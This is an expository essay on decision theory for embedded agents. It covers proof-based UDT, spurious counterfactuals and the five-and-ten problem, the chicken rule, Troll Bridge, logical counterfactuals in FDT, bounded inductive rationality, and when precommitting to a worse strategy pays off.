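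A program might instead try to learn its output by running a complete copy of itself before it decides. The copy would have to run a copy too, and so on. If the program's run finished in n steps, it would include the copy's run, which also takes n steps, and at least one step to use the result. Then n would be at least n + 1, which is impossible, so the run never finishes.

transhumanist_atom_understander (2026), in *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court*, turns this into a story about robots that deliver pizzas by launching them across an asteroid belt. Their planning computers can simulate either the pizza's flight or the whole space station, robots included. Every robot tries the full simulation once. It sees its simulated self start a simulation, in which another simulated self starts another, until the memory runs out. The robots go back to simulating only the flight, which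 tells them what they need to know because it leaves them out.

### Choosing by proof

Proof is sometimes much quicker than simulation. Nobody has to multiply out 3^1000 to show that it is odd, and a program can likewise prove things about its own output without running itself. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, presents a form of UDT built on this, from an idea he developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent is a program A inside a larger program U, the universe, and it has the source code of both. At its core, the algorithm works as follows:

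1. For each action a, find a proof of "if A returns a, then U returns u" for some utility u.
2. Return the action with the highest u.

The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe computer programs. In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to fill the boxes and again to pay out. U's code alone implies that U returns 1,000,000 if A takes only the opaque box and 1,000 if A takes both. If A finds proofs of both statements, it takes only the opaque box.

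This reasoning can fail because, in ordinary logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, even if Q is also false. A deterministic agent takes only one action, so for every other action a, "if A returns a, then U returns u" is true for every u. Slepnev's example is that if the agent had chosen differently, Santa would have appeared. Conditionals that are true only because their first half is false are called spurious counterfactuals, and an agent that acts on one can choose very badly.

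### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose A can take $5 or $10 and values only money, and U returns whatever amount A takes. In the version that Demski and Garrabrant analyse, A spends a long time looking for a proof that taking $5 leads to more utility than taking $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Surprisingly, if A searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

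The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof in PA". People who trust PA will believe □P → P for every sentence P, since they think that whatever PA proves is true. Löb showed that PA itself can prove this only for sentences it can already prove:

if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof uses a sentence S constructed to mean "if S has a proof, then P". Suppose S has a proof. Then PA can also prove that S has a proof, and from this and S it can prove P. So □P holds, and since we are assuming □P → P, P is true. This shows that if S has a proof, then P. That is what S means, so we have proved S. Since S has a proof, P follows.

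Now let P be the sentence "if A takes $5, U returns 5, and if A takes $10, U returns 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. A searches for long enough to find a proof that ranks $5 above $10, as P does.
3. So A takes the $5.
4. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
5. A does not take the $10, so "if A takes $10, U returns 0" is true because its condition is false.
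6. Both halves of P are true, so P is true. This establishes □P → P.
7. Lines 1 to 6 rely only on the source code of A and U, so PA can carry them out. PA proves □P → P.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
9. A finds a proof and takes the $5.

The conditional P is true, but only because A refuses the $10, and P is A's reason for refusing. Thinking for longer does not help, since the proof is valid and A's behaviour confirms it.

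People also make absurd predictions about options they are sure to reject. Someone about to take the $10 might say, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This does no harm because the prediction is about the worse option, whereas the program's absurd prediction is about the better one.

The program's fixed default of taking $10 simplifies the argument, but the problem also arises without it. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studies an agent with no default that, for each action, goes through a list of possible utilities in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove the action yields. Benson-Tilsen shows that the agent always ends up with either the action's true utility or the first utility on the list. It takes the $5 whenever the first utility on its list for $10 is lower than both 5 and the first utility on its list for $5, as when the $10 list starts with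 0 and the $5 list starts with 5.

The agent is vulnerable because it knows its own search order. Without that knowledge, it could not infer "I will find the proof that $10 yields 0 before the proof that $10 yields 10" from "there is a proof that $10 yields 0". If the argument worked regardless of search order, the same steps would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

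Looking for short proofs first helps only in simple worlds. The sensible proofs about $5 and $10 are very short, so an agent that starts with the shortest finds them and takes the $10. But if someone rewrites U as an equivalent program whose behaviour is hard to work out, the sensible proofs become long, while the spurious one hardly grows because it doesn't depend on the details of U.

Löb's theorem can also have good effects, such as leading programs to cooperate. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates. Otherwise it defects. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, a proof that both cooperate would make both cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof therefore exists, so both programs cooperate.

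In *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search* (November 2026), transhumanist_atom_understander wanted to remove the "otherwise" from such programs, because it requires the program to determine when to stop searching. The new program looks for reasons to cooperate and reasons to defect in a single search, but the first version always either cooperated or ran forever. A December follow-up, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, gives a version that cooperates with itself and defects against a program that always defects. transhumanist_atom_understander found its conditions for cooperating and defecting by brute force and has no rationale for them.

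### Acting against one's own proofs

Slepnev's full algorithm adds a first step, called the chicken rule or "playing chicken with the universe", which Nesov had worked out earlier that year. If PA proves that A will not take some action, A takes that action at once.

If PA proved that A does not take the $10, A would take it, and PA would have proved something false. So as long as PA proves only truths, it never proves that A will reject an action. This rules out the spurious counterfactuals. PA proves that taking the $10 yields 10. If it also proved that taking the $10 yields 0, it would follow that A doesn't take the $10, which PA cannot prove. Only the sensible conditional remains, so A takes the $10, and it never has to take an action because PA proved it wouldn't.

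The agents that Benson-Tilsen studies can get the effect of the chicken rule by starting every list with infinity, or with the highest possible utility. No other order guarantees the best action if the agent knows only which actions and utilities are possible.

The rule has several drawbacks. Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that can determine whether any given proof exists. An earlier version avoided this by limiting proof length, but the problem gives no basis for choosing the limit. Benson-Tilsen also objects that the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and that an agent able to edit its code might delete the rule.

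The discussion under Jessica Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* (2020) acknowledges that the rule also fails in a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gains by crossing a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Since PA is consistent, crossing is safe. But suppose PA proved that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent would then cross only if PA had also proved either that it wouldn't cross, which would trigger the chicken rule, or that crossing was profitable. Either way PA would be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if PA proved that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing would lead to an explosion. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and the agent doesn't cross.

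### Probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs has a similar difficulty. If it is certain that it won't do a, the ratio that defines P(x | a) is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Any number multiplied by 0 gives 0, so the rules of probability are compatible with any utility and give the agent no guidance, much as a false condition lets the proof-based agent prove any utility.

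If an agent is slightly uncertain about its own choice, the formula works, but its answers may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that it will take the $5. It thinks it would take the $10 only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably lose the money. It therefore values taking the $10 at almost nothing and takes the $5, as it expected. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example of an agent that always turns left because it expects to turn right only if it has gone insane. They add that uncertainty about the world doesn't prevent the mistake either, since an agent 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make it within that 95%.

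One participant in the discussion of Taylor's post believes that an agent could avoid both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge by treating conditional probabilities as basic. The agent could then have a sensible expectation about the result of an action it is sure to reject. It would still need a reason to have that expectation rather than an absurd one.

### Exploring and penalising certainty

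An agent that faces the same choice many times could learn what each action is worth by occasionally picking one at random. If it sometimes takes the $10, it will see that it receives $10. Scott Garrabrant discusses why a step like this is necessary in logical induction, a method that sets probabilities for mathematical claims by running a market of simulated traders. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is void when it takes the $5, so if the agent never takes the $10, a trader that bets the $10 is worthless never loses money on that bet.

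The agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. Even then, exploration shows only what happens when the agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it or regarded it as a freak event. An applicant who learned from this that stealing is profitable and made it a habit would not get the job.

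The same failure occurs in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent normally takes both boxes but explores 2% of the time, choosing between the two options by a coin toss. The predictor runs a copy of the agent that explores independently. The copy takes only the opaque box 1% of the time, so that box is full 1% of the time, whatever the agent does. Taking only the opaque box earns $10,000 on average and taking both earns $11,000, so the agent learns to keep taking both. If the agent and the copy used the same random numbers, they would explore together, and the agent would find $1,000,000 whenever it took only the opaque box. The discussion under Slepnev's post mentions this need for shared random numbers and describes it as unrealistic in problems like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

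A different remedy forbids the agent to be too sure of itself. Under the ε-chicken rule, an agent that gives an action a probability above 1 − ε must not take it. A graded version ranks actions by

E(U | a) − T · ln P(a)

where T is a small positive number. The second term gives a bonus to actions the agent thinks it is unlikely to take. Let T be 1, and suppose the agent wrongly values the $10 at 0. Once its probability of taking the $10 drops below about 0.7%, the bonus outweighs the $5 difference. It takes the $10 and discovers the mistake.

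The bonus remains after the agent has learned the true values, so the agent will still take the $5 about 0.7% of the time while the rule is in force. That error rate is acceptable when a mistake loses $5, but not when it means walking off a cliff. A smaller T makes errors rarer but also leaves the agent stuck in a false belief for longer. swordsintoploughshares (2018) reports in *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* that Garrabrant found that the ε-chicken rule solves the five-and-ten problem but creates others.

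### Whether ignorance protects the agent

The 2018 post looks for a better kind of ignorance than random noise. It calls one agent autonomous with respect to another if the other cannot predict it, and argues that an agent should be autonomous with respect to itself. An agent that can predict its own choice may settle into any self-confirming forecast, such as "I always take the $5" or "I always take the $10". Both are consistent, so consistency alone won't lead it to the better one. An agent that has not yet worked out its choice can consider each possibility separately and pick the best, so its uncertainty has "a protective effect". The post describes these ideas as intuition, not proof.

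Chris Leong questioned the claim in the comments, asking why an agent couldn't simply throw away harmful knowledge of itself, since agents ignore useless information in other situations. He admitted he did not have a solid argument.

His suggestion sometimes works. The pizza robots do something similar when they simulate only the flight. Benson-Tilsen notes that an agent could substitute each possible policy into the universe program and compute the outcome, without predicting what it will actually do. This gives the right answers as long as the agent knows where in the world its own choice enters.

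But an agent that forgets the sentence "I will take the $5" can still derive it from its source code, so it would also have to forget part of the code or refrain from drawing the conclusion. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast also depends on what the code returns, and the predictor may have written the program in another form. If the agent removes itself from its model but leaves that forecast in place, it will decide, like a CDT agent, that the boxes' contents are settled and take both. To remove the right things, the agent has to know what depends on its choice, which is what it was trying to find out.

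Benson-Tilsen tentatively concludes that a logically omniscient agent may have to cripple its own self-knowledge. He hopes that a theory of logical uncertainty will let agents reason sensibly about outputs they do not produce. Demski and Garrabrant warn that giving up omniscience isn't enough, because an agent with limited computing power may still happen to prove what it will do. Uncertainty about its own output helps an agent only if it lasts until the agent chooses and leaves the agent with reasonable expectations about every option.

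### The dispute over logical counterfactuals

A deterministic program seems to need logical counterfactuals to compare its options. These are claims about what would follow if a computation had an output other than its actual one. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, call them counterpossibles and discuss two ways to define them, one using proof search and the other using a graph. In the graph, one node stands for the output of the agent's algorithm, and arrows lead from it to everything that depends on it. Functional decision theory (FDT) uses such a graph, setting the node to each possible output in turn and reading off the results. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which defends FDT, says that a full specification of the theory will still need a non-trivial account of logical counterfactuals.

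Jessica Taylor (jessicata) argues in *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026) that no such account is possible. She considers suppositions such as "this program returns 10 on this input" when the program returns 5. PA can prove that it returns 5 by following the computation, so adding the supposition to PA produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows.

Suppose 7 × 8 were 54. Since 7 × 8 is 56, 54 would equal 56, 0 would equal 2, and it would follow that every number equals every other. A definite answer to "what if 7 × 8 were 54?" therefore requires giving up some part of arithmetic, and the question doesn't determine which part. FDT has to make such a choice for the agent's whole decision procedure while keeping enough arithmetic to calculate the payoffs.

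Yudkowsky and Soares already conceded that nobody knows how to construct the graph, and called this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. The same paper describes the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Taylor thinks it is philosophical. In her view, the problem is not well posed and the counterfactuals do not exist, so FDT is ill-defined. She applies this conclusion only to FDT as that paper defines it, not to UDT. But UDT still has to compare policies that the agent will not follow, so it needs some other way to compare them.

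Taylor had described two alternatives in 2020. One is counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. On this view, an agent can consider several possibilities only because it has not finished computing its choice. This fits proof-based UDT and has the same problem of spurious counterfactuals if the agent becomes sure of its choice too early.

The other alternative changes the source code along with the choice. Suppose a robot reads that its code is "A" and then goes left, as A dictates. If it had gone right, it would have had some other code, "B", and would have read "B" instead. This involves no contradiction, but a critic in the comments asked what a world containing B would be like. Suppose the robot has learned over many rounds that left pays $10 and right pays $5. A world whose robot goes right despite that experience might be very unusual,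 with $100 for going right. The real robot, imagining that world, could then go right and get only $5. Taylor replied that it is stranger still to imagine the code of a perfect optimiser producing the worse choice. That is a good point against logical counterfactuals, but it does not show that her own method would choose well.

Others are more hopeful. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* calls the problem "mostly settled" if some mathematics works out, though its author had not yet developed a detailed theory. *operationalizing fdt* tries to define the operation of setting a logical node, which Taylor thinks cannot be done. Demski and Garrabrant accept that agents may invent their counterfactuals but don't think this removes the puzzle, because people reliably take the $10 and a decision theory should be able to explain how.

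### Testing promises instead of imagining alternatives

The theory of bounded inductive rationality requires neither logical omniscience nor an account of what reward an untaken action would have brought. Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. The agent has a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent then chooses an option and estimates the reward it will get.

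A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of the promises, with the total shortfall growing without limit.

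Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the value of a distant binary digit of pi, either 0 or 1. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits better than chance, the bet pays 0.5 on average, so the hypothesis keeps its promises and the agent cannot go on rejecting it. A hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount also keeps its promises. The agent's estimate must therefore rise to at least the higher of the two promised amounts. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must actually earn that much. It learns to bet when the sure payment is below 0.5 and to take the payment when it is above 0.5.

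Under the same conditions, the agent can handle the offer that the omniscient agent could not. A hypothesis that recommends a₀ and promises ½ is always right, so the agent must come to average at least ½, which requires choosing a₀ nearly always. A hypothesis that recommends a₁ and promises 1 fails every test, because a₁ pays nothing whenever the agent chooses it. The agent never has to work out what a₁ would have paid in the rounds when it chose a₀.

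An agent that meets both conditions also does well in a repeated five-and-ten problem, where the $10 counts as a reward of 1 and the $5 as ½. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises a reward of 1 is right every time it is tested, so an agent that avoids the $10 cannot meet both conditions. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a given reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much on average.

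These guarantees hold only in the long run. They do not determine what an agent should do in a decision it will face only once, and the theory allows any number of early mistakes. The theory also does not provide the best way to spend ten hours of computing on a given problem, and its developers think no theory could.

The theory also covers only the reward for the present decision, which matters in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega visits repeatedly, and the agent doesn't decide whether to pay until the coin has landed tails. Refusing always leaves it $100 better off in that round, so it learns to refuse, and Omega pays it nothing on heads. If the agent instead had to choose before each toss whether to bind itself to pay, it would learn to bind itself, because that choice earns $4,950 more on average. The agent therefore has a use for precommitment, even after learning all it can from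 its rewards.

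## When committing to a worse strategy is worth it

In repeated counterfactual mugging, an agent binds itself because it knows that it would otherwise refuse to pay. An agent that has not finished computing its policy can have a different reason to commit. It may expect its later choice to be better than anything it could pick now, and still earn more by picking now. The argument has three premises:

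1. A bounded agent is uncertain of its own policy until it finishes computing it.
2. Some payoffs depend on what others believe about that policy beforehand.
3. A commitment that others can see and trust settles what they believe.

If all of these conditions hold, an agent can earn more with a worse policy that others know about than with a better one that nobody has worked out yet.

The Parfit's hitchhiker thought experiment shows how a person's payoff can depend on what someone else believes they will do. In the version in Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), a traveller with no money is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver who predicts people almost perfectly will take the traveller to the city only if he expects to receive $1,000 there, and he can't enforce payment. The rescue depends on what the driver believes in the desert, and it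 has already happened by the time the traveller reaches a cash machine.

Commitments settle such beliefs by changing what the agent can do later, or the consequences of doing it. Thomas Schelling wrote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the right to be sued is the power to make a promise. Someone who can't be sued will have trouble borrowing money, however honest they are.

### What others' knowledge is worth

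The following accounting is an illustration and not a standard result. Let U(p, q) be the payoff of policy p when others hold beliefs q about it. Write c for the policy the agent could commit to now, p* for the one it would choose after finishing its calculation, and q₀ for what others believe if it does not commit. All payoffs are averages over the possible results of the calculation. Committing changes the agent's payoff by

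U(c, c) − U(p*, q₀) = [U(c, c) − U(p*, p*)] + [U(p*, p*) − U(p*, q₀)]

where U(c, c) is the payoff when the agent follows c and others know it. The first bracket is the change in strategy quality. It is usually a loss, because further thought tends to find something better. The second bracket is the gain from others knowing the policy. Committing pays when this gain is larger than the loss.

Suppose an agent will soon do one of two tasks, X or Y, with a partner. The partner has to prepare in advance, and does so only if it is at least 90% sure which task is coming. If it prepares for the right one, the agent gets 10 minus the cost of the task, which is 2 for the cheaper task and 4 for the more expensive one. Otherwise the deal falls through and the agent gets 0. Which task is cheaper depends on a long calculation that neither party can finish in time, and both think the two answers are equally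 likely. The agent can't see which task the partner has prepared for.

An agent that waits will choose the better task. The partner knows this but gives each task a 50% chance of being the better one, so it does not prepare, and the agent gets 0. If the agent commits to X, the partner prepares for X. The agent then gets 8 if X is the better task and 6 if it is not, for an average of ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7. An optimal policy that the partner knew in advance would get 8. Compared with waiting, committing to X therefore loses 1 because X may be the worse task and gains 8 because the partner knows the choice in advance, for a net gain of 7.

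The result changes if the partner no longer needs to know in advance, or can find out for itself:

| The partner's situation | Agent waits | Agent commits to X |
|---|---|---|
| Must prepare early and can't do the calculation | 0 | 7 |
| Must prepare early but can do the calculation | 8 | 7 |
| Can prepare after the agent has chosen | 8 | 7 |

Commitment is valuable in this example because the partner is uncertain. The agent's own uncertainty only lowers the expected payoff from committing. If the agent already knew that X was cheaper but couldn't prove it to the partner, it could commit to X and earn 8. An agent that has time to finish the calculation before the partner must prepare should do so before committing.

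Unlike the hitchhiker, the agent here also has no temptation to break its word, because choosing Y after the partner has prepared for X would ruin the deal. A believable announcement would work as well as a contract, since the partner only needs to know what to expect.

Few commitments are completely reliable. Suppose a fault might erase the agent's commitment, leaving it to do whichever task turns out cheaper. If the commitment survives with probability k, the partner should expect X with probability k + ½(1 − k), which reaches 90% when k is 0.8. At that point the agent earns 0.8 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.4 on average, since it earns nothing the one time in ten that it does Y with a partner that has prepared for X. If k is any lower, the partner does not prepare and the agent earns nothing.

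An agent can also do worse when others know its policy. A player who commits to rock loses every game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows this. Schwarz discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem called Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon gives a million to anyone it believes is disposed to take both boxes. Someone who had publicly committed to taking one box would do badly. The agent therefore needs some idea of who will learn of its commitment and how they will respond.

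### Good's theorem

In the example, waiting is better when nobody else needs to know the agent's choice, because the calculation gives the agent useful information. The statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson published a forerunner in 1931.

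Suppose an agent can act now, or first learn the answer to some question at no cost and then act. Acting now is worth

max over a of Σ P(s) · U(a, s)

where a is an action and the sum runs over the possible states s of the world. Learning first is worth

Σ P(e) · [max over a of Σ P(s | e) · U(a, s)]

where the outer sum runs over the possible answers e. Whatever the answer, the agent can still take the action that looked best beforehand. If it always did so, the second formula would give the same value as the first. Choosing the best action for each answer can only do as well or better, and it does strictly better if some answer would change the agent's mind. In the example, learning which task is cheaper raises the agent's payoff from 7 to 8.

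The proof assumes that the agent will use the information well and that getting it does not change the states that the payoffs depend on. The second condition fails when a partner must prepare in advance. If the agent plans to learn first and choose afterwards, the partner does not prepare, so the agent no longer has a choice between payoffs of 6 and 8 when it acts. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Wolfgang Schwarz calls the conclusion "clearly false" when it is stated without such conditions.

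An agent that follows UDT can account for both kinds of case. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* explains that such an agent may well let its future action depend on future information. It will do so if its prior favours that policy, but it may refuse if other agents would exploit the dependence. An updateless agent therefore has no general reason to avoid learning.

Good's proof does not quite describe learning by finishing a calculation, because an agent that satisfied all the axioms of probability would already know the answer. The proof still works if the agent's probabilities for the possible answers behave like ordinary probabilities, as they do when it gives X and Y a half each. Some agents may be able to say only that X has between a 30% and a 70% chance of being cheaper. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with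 such imprecise beliefs, given plausible theories of how they should decide. The agent in the task example does not need the theorem, because the finished calculation guarantees it 8 and an uninformed choice can never earn more than that.

### Commitment without an outside party

Good's theorem suggests that an agent's uncertainty about its own policy is not, by itself, a reason to commit. There might be exceptions when separate instances of the agent can't communicate, when thinking uses up time or other resources, or when the agent distrusts its later self.

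Suppose the same program runs on two machines that can't communicate, and the deal succeeds only if both choose the same task. If the machines receive identical inputs, they make identical choices. But suppose each has its own incomplete data and identifies the cheaper task with probability a, independently of the other. The pair earns 8 if both are right, 6 if both are wrong and 0 if they disagree, so relying on the calculation is worth

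8a² + 6(1 − a)²

At a = 0.8, this is 5.36. It exceeds 7 only when a is above about 0.93, so instances less accurate than that would do better if they had all agreed on X beforehand.

In this case commitment helps without any outsider, but each instance, like the partner, has to match a choice it can't predict. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as under UDT 1.1, can select "always do X" and needs no further commitment. This requires both instances to compare policies from the same starting point, before their separate data influence the choice.

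The effort of thinking is a weaker reason to commit. Suppose that finishing the calculation would reduce the payoff by 1.5 for the single agent whose partner can prepare at the last moment. The agent would get 6.5 by calculating, so it should do X and take the 7. But it can get the 7 without binding itself, by leaving the question open and never returning to it, and it can then still change its mind if somebody gives it the answer. Binding helps only if the agent would otherwise keep reopening the question and lose more by thinking than it gains.

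An agent like that has reason to distrust its later self. *Pre-commitment*, a reference entry on LessWrong, lists protection against one's own bad decisions as a use of precommitment, along with influencing other players and doing well against predictors. A commitment made for self-protection can work even if no one else knows about it.

How much distrust is needed depends on what the later self might do. Suppose it picks the cheaper task with probability a. Waiting is then worth 8a + 6(1 − a), which is below 7 only if a is below one half. So a later self that reasons poorly is still worth waiting for, unless it does worse than a coin toss. A small risk of disaster matters much more. If the later self has probability d of doing something that costs 20, and otherwise picks the cheaper task, waiting is worth

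8(1 − d) − 20d = 8 − 28d

This falls below 7 once d is above about 3.6%.

The reason to commit here is a specific fear about the later self, which an agent can have whether or not it knows exactly what it will do. The professor in Hieronymi's example has good reason to bind himself because he knows he will never write the review. An agent that trusts its later reasoning may have nothing to gain from binding itself, even if it has no idea what it will decide. Demski and colleagues suggest that trust between an agent's earlier and later moments can serve as a general condition of rationality. An agent that meets this condition would need more than uncertainty about its later decision to justify preventing it.

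### Binding and resolute choice

Philosophers often discuss binding in cases where the agent knows what it will do and can foresee that the result will be terrible. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe Donald, who has just arrived in Purgatory. God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Donald thinks Heaven is as good as Hell is bad, so he accepts. At the end of that day, and of every day after it, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in Hell. If Donald stopped after ten deals, he would get ten days in Hell and then twenty in Heaven. But each new deal is worth accepting, so he spends eternity in Hell.

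In another of their puzzles, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. The first is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. He offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether the total is infinite, so Eve has reason to take every piece, and she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to take only the first ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

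Eve needs a binding commitment because she makes each decision separately and can't control the later ones. She has no partner to convince, and she may know that she will take every piece. The two-task agent could fully control its later choice and still need to commit, because its partner has to prepare before the agent makes that choice. An agent that chose its whole policy at the start could avoid Eve's problem by choosing one that stops after a finite number of pieces, though there is no best number, since one more piece is always slightly better.

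Arntzenius and his co-authors do not think Eve or Donald has reasoned badly. They reject a special standard of rationality for whole sequences of decisions, because people face individual decisions at particular times. If each choice is rational, they argue, the agent is beyond criticism on decision-theoretic grounds. The agent lacks the ability to bind itself, which would be extremely useful in some situations.

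Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, calls the general form of this defence the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle. He points out that it would affect several other disputes, including the argument that EDT is better than CDT because EDT agents get rich in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that could bind itself before the prediction would also get rich, so under the principle, the fact that CDT agents stay poor when they can't bind themselves would not count against CDT. Meacham thinks the principle fails for reasons similar to those that undermine an earlier defence, which relied on letting agents randomize between their options.

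In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek observe that Eve is much like someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a person can be led to pay for a series of trades that returns them to the option they started with. Eve can be exploited in a similar way, although none of her preferences is obviously faulty. The paper examines binding as one of several possible remedies.

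Meacham also distinguishes two things that "binding" can mean. On one reading, an agent that can bind itself has extra options, because it can select a complete plan now and get the outcome the plan would have produced. On the other, it has extra willpower and always carries out its plans. Extra options clearly help Eve, but extra willpower does not as long as she follows standard decision theory. Under that theory she should take the next piece whatever she planned, so she would have to violate it to stop after ten pieces.

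Edward McClennen defended this kind of disobedience in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). His "resolute" agent adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out, even when it would choose differently if it considered the later choice afresh. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will do at each later stage and picks the best plan it can expect to follow.

*Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* shows how the two approaches differ. Before seeing into the boxes, the agent may put $1,001 in escrow, to be returned only if it takes one box. With the money in escrow, taking the extra $1,000 would leave it $1 worse off. A short-sighted EDT agent sees no advantage in the deposit, since taking one box brings $1,000,000 with or without it, so even a small fee would deter the agent. If a sophisticated agent expects to take both boxes without the deposit and only one with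 it, it has good reason to pay. A resolute agent can decide to take one box without making the deposit.

Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys the arguments that it can. Some hold that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision. Others evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and argue that it is rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even against one's present preferences. The case for not reconsidering is likely to appeal to an agent with limited computing power, since reconsidering takes time.

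Resolution could replace a contract in the two-task example, but the agent would still have to settle on X before finishing the calculation, and the partner would have to know that it had. A person's resolve is harder to inspect than money in escrow. On McClennen's theory, an agent needs no external device when others can already tell what it has resolved to do.

### Committing after the fact

Someone who accepts UDT may object that the agent doesn't need to commit early, because it can wait and then do what it would have wanted to commit to.

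This works for the hitchhiker, who reaches the city, sees that a commitment to pay would have been worthwhile, and pays. The driver can foresee this because the reasoning is short and has only one plausible conclusion.

In the two-task example, however, committing to X and committing to Y would have been equally good, so "the task I would have committed to" doesn't pick out either one. The partner can't use it to decide what to prepare for. The agent can solve this problem by arbitrarily choosing one task and publicly committing to it.

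If one task looked slightly better beforehand, the agent might manage without a commitment. Suppose both parties think X has a 51% chance of being the cheaper task. Committing to X would then be worth 0.51 × 8 + 0.49 × 6 = 7.02, and committing to Y would be worth 6.98. A partner that knows both numbers, and knows that the agent reasons this way, can prepare for X, and the agent earns 7.02 on average without announcing anything. But the partner must be at least 90% sure that the agent earlier thought X was more likely to be cheaper, and it could easily misjudge a difference of one percentage point in an estimate the agent never stated.

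The agent also has to decide how much its imagined earlier self knows. If that earlier self knows the result of the finished calculation, it will "commit" to the cheaper task, which amounts to waiting. If the agent removes too much of what it has learned, it may hold itself to a plan that a few minutes' thought would have ruled out. There is no agreed rule for how much to remove. FDT also needs logical counterfactuals, which Taylor (jessicata) thinks do not exist.

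The objection holds when other parties can reliably work out what the agent would have committed to. If they need a visible sign before they act, the objection fails, and an agent that wants the benefit has to choose early enough for them to see its choice.

### Commitment theory and rational choice

Another objection is that commitment, though useful, has nothing to do with rational choice. In his post, Schmied suggests that theories such as FDT belong to a separate subject, which he calls commitment theory. Decision theory studies which choices are rational, while commitment theory studies "how, precisely, we should force our future selves to be irrational."

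He begins with blackmail by a predictor, where everyone agrees it would be good to commit beforehand to refusing. He then proposes a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Someone who makes this commitment will pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, though they will regret losing the $1,000. They will act as FDT recommends without having to believe that paying is rational.

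His hardest example is Bomb*, adapted from a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. The last person in the universe must choose between two transparent boxes. The right box contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up, and the left contains a real bomb that will burn the person to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the real bomb there only if it expected the person to choose the right box on seeing a bomb in the left one. Its chance of error was one in a trillion trillion. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death.

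Before the prediction, someone who commits to the right box is almost certain to face hours of cleaning, while someone who commits to the left box almost always finds it empty and has only a 10⁻²⁴ probability of burning to death. Committing to the left box is therefore better in expectation if burning to death is less than 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Critics think taking the left box is absurd once the bomb is in plain view. Schmied reports that Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the main paper on FDT, calls it "insane". On Schmied's account, people can agree that taking the left box is terrible at that point and that committing to it beforehand would have been wise.

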